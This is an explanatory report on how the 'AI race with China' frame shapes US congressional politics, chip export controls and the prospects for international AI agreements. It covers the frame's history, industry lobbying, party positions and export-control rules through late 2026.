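# The bipartisan China-competition frame and its effect on international AI agreements

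## What is the China-competition frame, and where did it come from?

The China-competition frame presents choices about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as moves in a contest that the United States must win against China. Republicans and Democrats in Washington both use it, usually under the name "the AI race", in arguments over chip exports, power plants, state laws, copyright and military budgets. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu argues in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026) that race talk breeds mistrust and so undermines international co-operation on AI. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks officials are right to worry about the military and economic advantage at stake.

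The word "frame" comes from the study of political communication. As Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* explains, Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, the moral stakes and the remedy. In talk of an AI race, the problem is that America may lose its lead. The cause is a Chinese state bent on overtaking it, helped by red tape at home. The moral stakes are democracy against authoritarian rule, and the remedy is to build faster, keep technology out of Chinese hands, or both. Entman adds that frames can draw attention away from other aspects. For example, a senator who asks only whether a safety-testing bill would help China may never ask whether the tests would work.

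### What "AI race" asserts

The China-competition frame combines three separate claims: that the United States and China compete in AI, that one of them can win decisively, and that speed is therefore the right policy.

Few people dispute that the competition is real. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, agrees that it is but calls the race framing "incomplete" in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*.

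Decisive victory is a much bigger claim. Its strongest version rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as AI so powerful that whoever controls it can take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The case for speed also includes a judgment about risk. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying of military AI that "speed wins", and that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

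Some people accept only part of this. The writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, wants the United States to lead but doubts that either country could get a decisive strategic advantage, because Chinese labs would probably follow any American breakthrough closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Arbel and Tokson value an American lead but see no reason for it to replace the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that Washington applies to drugs or cars.

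The differences matter for diplomacy because a government that expects a single permanent winner has far more to fear from any deal that slows it down. Rivals who merely compete can still sign agreements, as Washington and Moscow did through much of the Cold War.

### Chips, export controls and the forms of agreement

An AI chip is a processor designed to perform many simple calculations at once. Companies fill data centres with these chips to train AI models and run those models for users. American firms design the best chips and control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about ten percent for Chinese companies, according to Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). An export control is a rule that forbids companies to sell a listed good abroad or requires them to get a government licence first. The United States has applied such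 controls to advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the controls have raised costs and increased uncertainty for Chinese developers.

Unlike export controls, which the US government can impose alone, an international AI agreement needs another country to take part. Such agreements range from incident hotlines to binding treaties. A US president can choose among four main forms, which differ in whose consent they require at home.

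| Form | Consent needed in Washington | Legally binding between states? | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START nuclear treaty with Russia, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Yes | SALT I interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing legal powers | Yes | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
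| Political commitment | The president alone | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so in practice it needs votes from both. An attitude that the two parties share therefore affects treaties most. It affects political commitments least, because they need no vote. But a later president can drop a political commitment as easily as an earlier one made it, as Donald Trump did when he left the Iran deal in 2018.

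### From a Senate hearing to the AI Action Plan

On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI. He still presented China as one of several competitors, warning in his opening statement that "ceding leadership" to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would leave the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the witnesses.

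Eight months later, China's State Council published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set out to build the country's "first-mover advantage" in AI. Its best-known goal was to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Policymakers in Washington saw the plan as a challenge. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to this moment. Cruz's hearing suggests they began somewhat earlier, but it is fair to say that the plan turned a general worry about foreign rivals into a worry about China.

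The best counts of how far the frame had spread by then come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It recorded 1,702 uses of a "Competition" frame, more than for killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush. Even in 2020, however, the frame appeared in only 1.3 percent of AI articles, and its share had peaked in 2015, before either Cruz's hearing or China's plan. The figures are a loose guide to talk about China because they also include rivalry between companies. An earlier CSET study of three news outlets, *Mainframes*, is more informative about Washington. It separated uses of the frame that only explained events from uses meant to motivate a change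 of policy. The Americans most associated with the motivating kind came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Congress had by then created a body that brought those groups together, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. When it released an interim report in 2019, the policy analyst William Carter said in Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* that "being mean to China is an easy political sell for both parties". In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research funding, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission closed that October, and Schmidt and its former director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued its work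 through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

Under President Biden, according to Liu, officials came to believe that AGI was close, might arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Chips were the obvious chokepoint. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

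On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. On the same day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on developers. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. This justified the decision after the fact, since Trump was hardly responding to a model released that day. But the argument persisted, and calls for deregulation multiplied.

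By July 2025 the frame was official policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", opened by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster data centre construction and government purchasing, and pressure against state AI laws. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks defined victory as a world running on American technology, which implied selling more of it abroad. Biden's officials had treated the same rivalry as a reason to limit chip exports.

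### Who promoted the frame, and who gained

Companies were using China as an argument against regulation years before that. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that if the US restricted American work on facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer photographed his notes for the hearing, which the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes. If senators proposed splitting up his company, he planned to answer that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

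The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, traces the same argument through later disputes. In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills, and twelve former senior defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. China was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, which weakened the argument. Biden also rejected it in his July 2021 order on competition, saying that tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to monopolies abroad.

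AI companies invoked competition with China more prominently once generative AI arrived. On the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data and defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. When the administration asked for comments on its coming Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language about competition from Anthropic and Google. These public documents leave little doubt that the companies promoted the frame.

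It is harder to show that companies gained from promoting the frame. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Over roughly the same years, by Liu's account, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale a $249 million deal, while the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing is consistent with the companies having influenced this spending, but the Pentagon might have bought much of this anyway. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became one of Trump's senior technology officials. The most direct beneficiaries were probably companies that wanted fewer rules, since the Action Plan gave them much of what they had asked for. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, stood to lose sales from export controls. It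 called them "misguided", then used the same language of competition to argue that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

Much of this account rests on Liu's article in Transformer, which discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which Liu names among the influences on Biden's chip policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million, so its funding does not consistently favour one side. Still, the article is a critique of the race backed by a funder worried about AI catastrophe, and it draws on a paper Liu wrote with Transformer's editor and others.

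Defenders of the frame can fairly reply that some of its advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, as Liu concedes. Several of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls came from policy research, and one, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. The rivalry is also older than most of the lobbying. Cruz gave his warning before Zuckerberg gave his, and China's government announced its ambitions itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already worried about the dangers of race rhetoric, but as early as November 2017 they accepted in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy" by companies and states.

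The companies attached their own requests to a contest that already existed, and Washington made that easy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Khawam says that the competition is real, but that politicians use it to "unlock" policies, from overriding state laws to faster building, that should be judged on their own merits.

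## What do the two parties in Congress agree on, and where do they split?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress largely agree that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and should keep China from getting its best chips. They disagree about which domestic policies would keep the country ahead, and about how Donald Trump has handled chip sales to China. Members also disagree about whether to hold talks on AI with Beijing, but that disagreement doesn't closely follow party lines.

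### The shared premise

House Republicans created the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in 2023 and gave both parties seats on it. The committee cannot send bills to the House floor, but it investigates, holds hearings and proposes laws for other committees to take up. The transcript of its 25 June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, is a good record of how members of both parties talk about AI and China.

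The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, opened by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre and said, "This isn't about left or right." The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". They introduced a bill that day to stop federal agencies using Chinese and Russian AI models. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, went further than either. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and predicted that the first nation to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably be the superpower of the century. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, also invoked the Manhattan Project.

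None of the fourteen members who spoke disputed that America had to lead. This is weaker evidence of agreement across Congress than it seems, because the committee exists to study the rivalry with China and the hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so a sceptic would have had little reason to attend.

But the same view prevails on committees that do write laws. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, told a think-tank audience in June 2026 that "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, has spoken of an "overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". In March 2026 their committee voted 42–0 for a bill requiring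 ways to verify where advanced chips end up.

In the Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, calls AI "a moral race for our country" against its "biggest adversary". Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote the Senate's version of the chip-tracking bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, joined the Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch on a bill to keep chipmaking equipment from China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Schumer, Kim and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, held a news conference to demand votes on these bills. Schumer said Trump "is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

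### One race, opposite remedies

Members of both parties accept the China-competition frame but disagree on most domestic AI policy. These examples come from the June 2025 hearing and from Roll Call's earlier survey of how members invoke the AI race with China.

| Member | What the member wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie (R, Kentucky) | Faster permits for infrastructure | China builds faster, and "that's who we're competing with" |
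| Andy Barr (R, Kentucky) | More coal production | China is building new coal-fired power plants |
| Darin LaHood (R, Illinois) | A hearing for the proposed moratorium on state AI laws | A patchwork of state rules might hold America back |
| Ritchie Torres (D, New York) | Tax credits for clean energy | China added about eight times as much generating capacity in 2024 |
| Jill Tokuda (D, Hawaii) | More money for federal standards and cybersecurity agencies | China is investing heavily to lead the world by 2030 |
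| Shontel Brown (D, Ohio) | Apprenticeships and AI training | Workers are America's "greatest competitive advantage" |
| Gregory Meeks (D, New York) | Tighter limits on chip sales | Trump used export controls as "a bargaining chip" in tariff talks |

Barr and Torres both started from the number of power plants China was building, but Barr concluded that America needed coal and Torres that it needed solar. Each had picked the remedy that his party already liked. The parties use similar language about China, but they don't share an AI policy. They mostly agree on what to deny China, such as chips, chipmaking machines and Americans' data.

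Members at the hearing also split on safety, though less clearly along party lines. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked whether getting safety right would cost America the race. Krishnamoorthi thought that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. He was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that bind people. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted government to "get out of the way" of innovators, but he also worried about AI that conducts its own research in ways people cannot control. He agreed with a witness that AI able to build its own successors would cross "a critical red line".

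### Why Republican hawks went quiet in 2025

In 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some AI chips to China, backed large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and repeatedly delayed enforcing the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. China hawks had reason to object to all of this, but according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*, most Republicans voiced general concern and did not challenge the president. Democrats wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to testify about the chip sales, but Warren's office said that no Republican would support calling him. The main exception was Moolenaar, who openly opposed letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had previously been barred from selling there.

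Loyalty to Trump explains much of this. Banks favoured restricting chip exports to China, but his spokesperson said he "trusts the president's judgment" and considered Trump the strongest president ever on China. Republicans also wanted to protect their own bills. Banks was promoting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers first. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described it as a way for Congress to regain some control over exports without contradicting Trump's H20 policy.

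Deference to Trump seems to explain Banks's position on the chip sales better than agreement with Sacks and Nvidia does. They argued for spreading American technology on the grounds that Chinese companies that bought American chips would rely less on Huawei's. A member could accept that argument and still believe in the race, but Banks's spokesperson defended the sales by appealing to trust in Trump instead.

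The deference weakened during 2026. In December 2025, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the government taking a 25 percent share, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported objections from both parties. The 42–0 vote followed in March. By September, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of Senate Armed Services, had agreed to put Cotton's bill into a package of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. The package also included the Ricketts bill.

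Republicans broke openly with Trump over Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia only after the party lost both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Huang resigned on 12 November after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore technology company who is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Mollman's *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* reports that Trump then personally persuaded the board to take him back. Nvidia said senior officials had satisfied it that there was no security risk, although an independent investigation was unfinished.

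John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked publicly who in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. Cotton said that Congress had "much to investigate" and would pass the chip bills "one way or the other" (Jimison (2026), *Republicans Break With Trump Over Jensen Huang*). On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which gave Democrats the kind of public questioning they had failed to get a year earlier. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, began by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting security at risk for profit.

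Republican opinion of China had probably changed much less than the political risk of crossing Trump. *Republicans are finding their voice* (Kight, 2026) quotes a senator who told Axios that colleagues "understand their future depends on it". *Trump's Iron Grip on the GOP Is Weakening on Capitol Hill* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Republicans were also asserting themselves over spending, trade and war powers, which are not necessarily related to chips. Electoral defeat cannot fully explain Republicans' willingness to oppose Trump, since the March vote and Wicker's decision came first. Still, the episode suggests that a popular president can make concessions to China that his party would condemn from almost anyone else.

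### Who would talk to Beijing?

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss ways to keep powerful AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists or criminals. The reactions of three senators, published by the news site Semafor, did not divide along party lines.

James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks. He wanted the two countries to discuss limits "so there is some kind of international agreement", and expected AI to threaten China's society as well as America's. Kim, a former diplomat, said he was "not opposed" but needed details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did not "see the path right now". He doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of American intellectual property.

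Blumenthal's answer is surprising because few senators have done more on AI safety. In September 2025 he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing. The tests would cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. Blumenthal takes that danger seriously enough to legislate against it but still sees no point in discussing it with China. At the 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi likewise proposed safety rules for AGI and a harder line on Beijing but did not propose talks.

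The three senators differed in how far they trusted China and in what they thought America might lose by talking. Party loyalty may have played some part, since Lankford was backing a president of his own party and Blumenthal was doubting one from the other, but three people are far too few to tell. Their disagreement does show that people who worry about AI don't necessarily support diplomacy.

Members who want to win the AI race can also support diplomacy. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the 2025 hearing that "we have to win this race" and, almost immediately afterwards, that the world needed "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He reasoned that America would follow decent norms anyway, so an agreement would mainly restrain its adversaries. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst testifying at the hearing, replied that "we are so far from that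 at this point."

### The dissenters

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has moved furthest from the China-competition frame. According to MeriTalk, he called for limited cooperation with China before the May summit. Under his proposal, the two countries would share technical information, work on safety standards for models and consider "AI redlines", possibly including restrictions on superintelligence that people could not control. He compared this to Cold War nuclear arms agreements.

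Sanders had already introduced a bill in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to halt the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without adequate AI safety laws, including allies. Most chip bills in Congress single out China or other adversaries.

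In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a system of model review in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The act defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition would cover much of what other people call AGI.

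The bill's short international section would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The published outline names no negotiating partner and does not explain how anyone would check compliance. It also does not make the American ban conditional on a Chinese one, and a China hawk would surely attack that first. Sanders answers that the danger lies in building systems that humanity cannot control, "at home and around the world". He and Casar still kept export controls, which shows how widely Congress accepts them.

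Support for the bill was unclear at its launch, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), though Sanders had found an ally against data centres in Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon is a fierce critic of the Chinese government, so the two may not agree on a deal with Beijing.

Republican doubts about the race have been milder. At a hearing in January 2026, Blake Moore of Utah complained that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace". "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and he asked what strategies were behind the talk. He did not say that the contest was unreal or that Washington should negotiate.

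### What the Democratic majorities may change

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries is due to become Speaker of the House, and Schumer expects to lead the Senate majority. Meeks is likely to chair House Foreign Affairs, and Warren would normally take over Senate Banking. Those two committees oversee export controls, so their chairs matter a good deal for China policy. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair House Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the Science Committee.

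The new chairs will be able to summon witnesses and choose what reaches a vote. Domestic AI rules will get much more attention. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models, and other Democrats want to settle when companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump could veto any of these bills, and an override would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. It would be easier to attach provisions to must-pass bills such as the NDAA. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* covers the plans of Sanders and Casar, but also quotes Scott Peters, a moderate from California, who called the AI discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact".

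The new majority may well be tougher on China than the old one, at least about chips. Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and Schumer says Democrats will pursue "anyone selling out our national security for financial gain" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). In *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (Zhou, 2026), the Chinese analyst Gao Zihao expects a return to Biden's approach of systematically containing Chinese technology through laws, export controls and allies, with a limited dialogue on security. His forecast seems to fit what leading Democrats have promised, although Trump will still conduct the diplomacy.

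The new House must decide whether to renew the Select Committee, which may not survive in its present form. Moolenaar has asked Democrats to keep it, citing "the high-stakes technology competition in AI" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar* (2026)). Meeks wants to move its work to the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Central News Agency's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel propose keeping the committee but changing its name and rhetoric. They would also have it look for realistic ways to cooperate with China on problems that they say neither country can solve alone, including AI.

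## What do chip export controls restrict, and why do both parties back them?

American export controls bar companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, without a government licence. Both parties back the controls mainly because computing power is the AI input that the US government can most easily withhold. The controls have never been a complete ban. Presidents Biden and Trump each let Nvidia sell China chips weaker than its best, and much of the dispute in Congress is about how much weaker they should be.

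### Why Washington chose chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Computing power depends on chips, which are physical goods that officials can count and stop at a port, whereas a researcher can email an algorithm abroad. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Officials call this concentration a chokepoint because pressure on a few companies can limit how much AI a country trains and runs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI, for civilian as well as military uses.

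The theory assumes that Chinese developers cannot make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods. DeepSeek's R1 was only partial evidence against that, because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips. The theory also assumes that Chinese chipmakers will not catch up soon. The controls may help them do so, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a good reason to put up with Huawei's chips while Huawei improves them.

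### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, issued the first rule in October 2022. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 for computing speed and exchanged at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with neighbouring chips. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 based on 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

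BIS also applied the rule to chips that foreign factories make with American software or tools. Without that provision, TSMC could have made equivalent chips in Taiwan for Chinese customers.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly and so needed no licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about half the old threshold but had fast memory, which is an advantage for running trained models. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

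| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Designed for the 2023 limits; halted, then allowed, in 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | BIS has considered applications case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Barred in practice |

The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses an application unless the exporter shows an exceptional reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, an exporter that meets the conditions has a fair chance of approval. When Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200, BIS moved that chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, which had itself been controversial.

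Biden's officials had wanted to go much further, and in their last days in office they issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump's officials announced they would not enforce the rule.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

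The most obvious way around the controls is smuggling, in which a buyer in a third country orders servers and ships them on to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive admitted on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

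Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that a buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips this way without licences, but Trump officials disputed that any gap had existed. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers considered the statement more a clarification than a new restriction.

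Renting chips was a clearer gap, because it was legal. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a data centre in Malaysia. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed making American cloud companies check their customers' identities. Gottheimer complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

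The administration acted before Congress did, through an interim rule that BIS filed on 16 November and that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a limit, set at a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips or 330 B200s. A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred chips, but training a leading model takes many thousands. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer's computing across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

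The same rule is meant to curb smuggling by requiring licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. It was probably the first to come after the scandal, but work on it probably began earlier. Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited", and a text this complicated can hardly have been started in the four days after Huang resigned. Unusually for an agency announcing its own regulation, BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and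 directed its release.

### Deny China chips, or keep it dependent?

Most China hawks want to deny China good chips for as long as possible. David Sacks and Nvidia favour selling China chips a step or two behind the best, so that Chinese developers keep building with American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar argument for the H20 sales in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology.

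Their argument depends on software as much as hardware. Developers write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Chinese engineers stay with CUDA, Huawei gets less revenue and learns less from customers, while Nvidia gets revenue that it can spend on designing its next generation of chips. On this view, a ban protects Huawei from competition in an enormous market.

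Supporters of denial reply that China is short of chips of every kind. A Chinese company that buys 10,000 H200s will probably still buy whatever Huawei can make, so the American chips would add to China's total rather than replace Huawei's. They also doubt that dependence would last, because the Chinese government has strong reasons to end it.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the administration's licensing figures. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Exporters had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story covering approvals from December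 2025 to May 2026, reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both companies as linked to China's military.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips had gone to companies on that list. That figure is correct for approvals rather than deliveries, and few of the chips seem to have arrived. Reuters found no deliveries by May, and in July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that there had been "very few".

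Sales later picked up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. On 17 November the company's interim chief, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped and gave no reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

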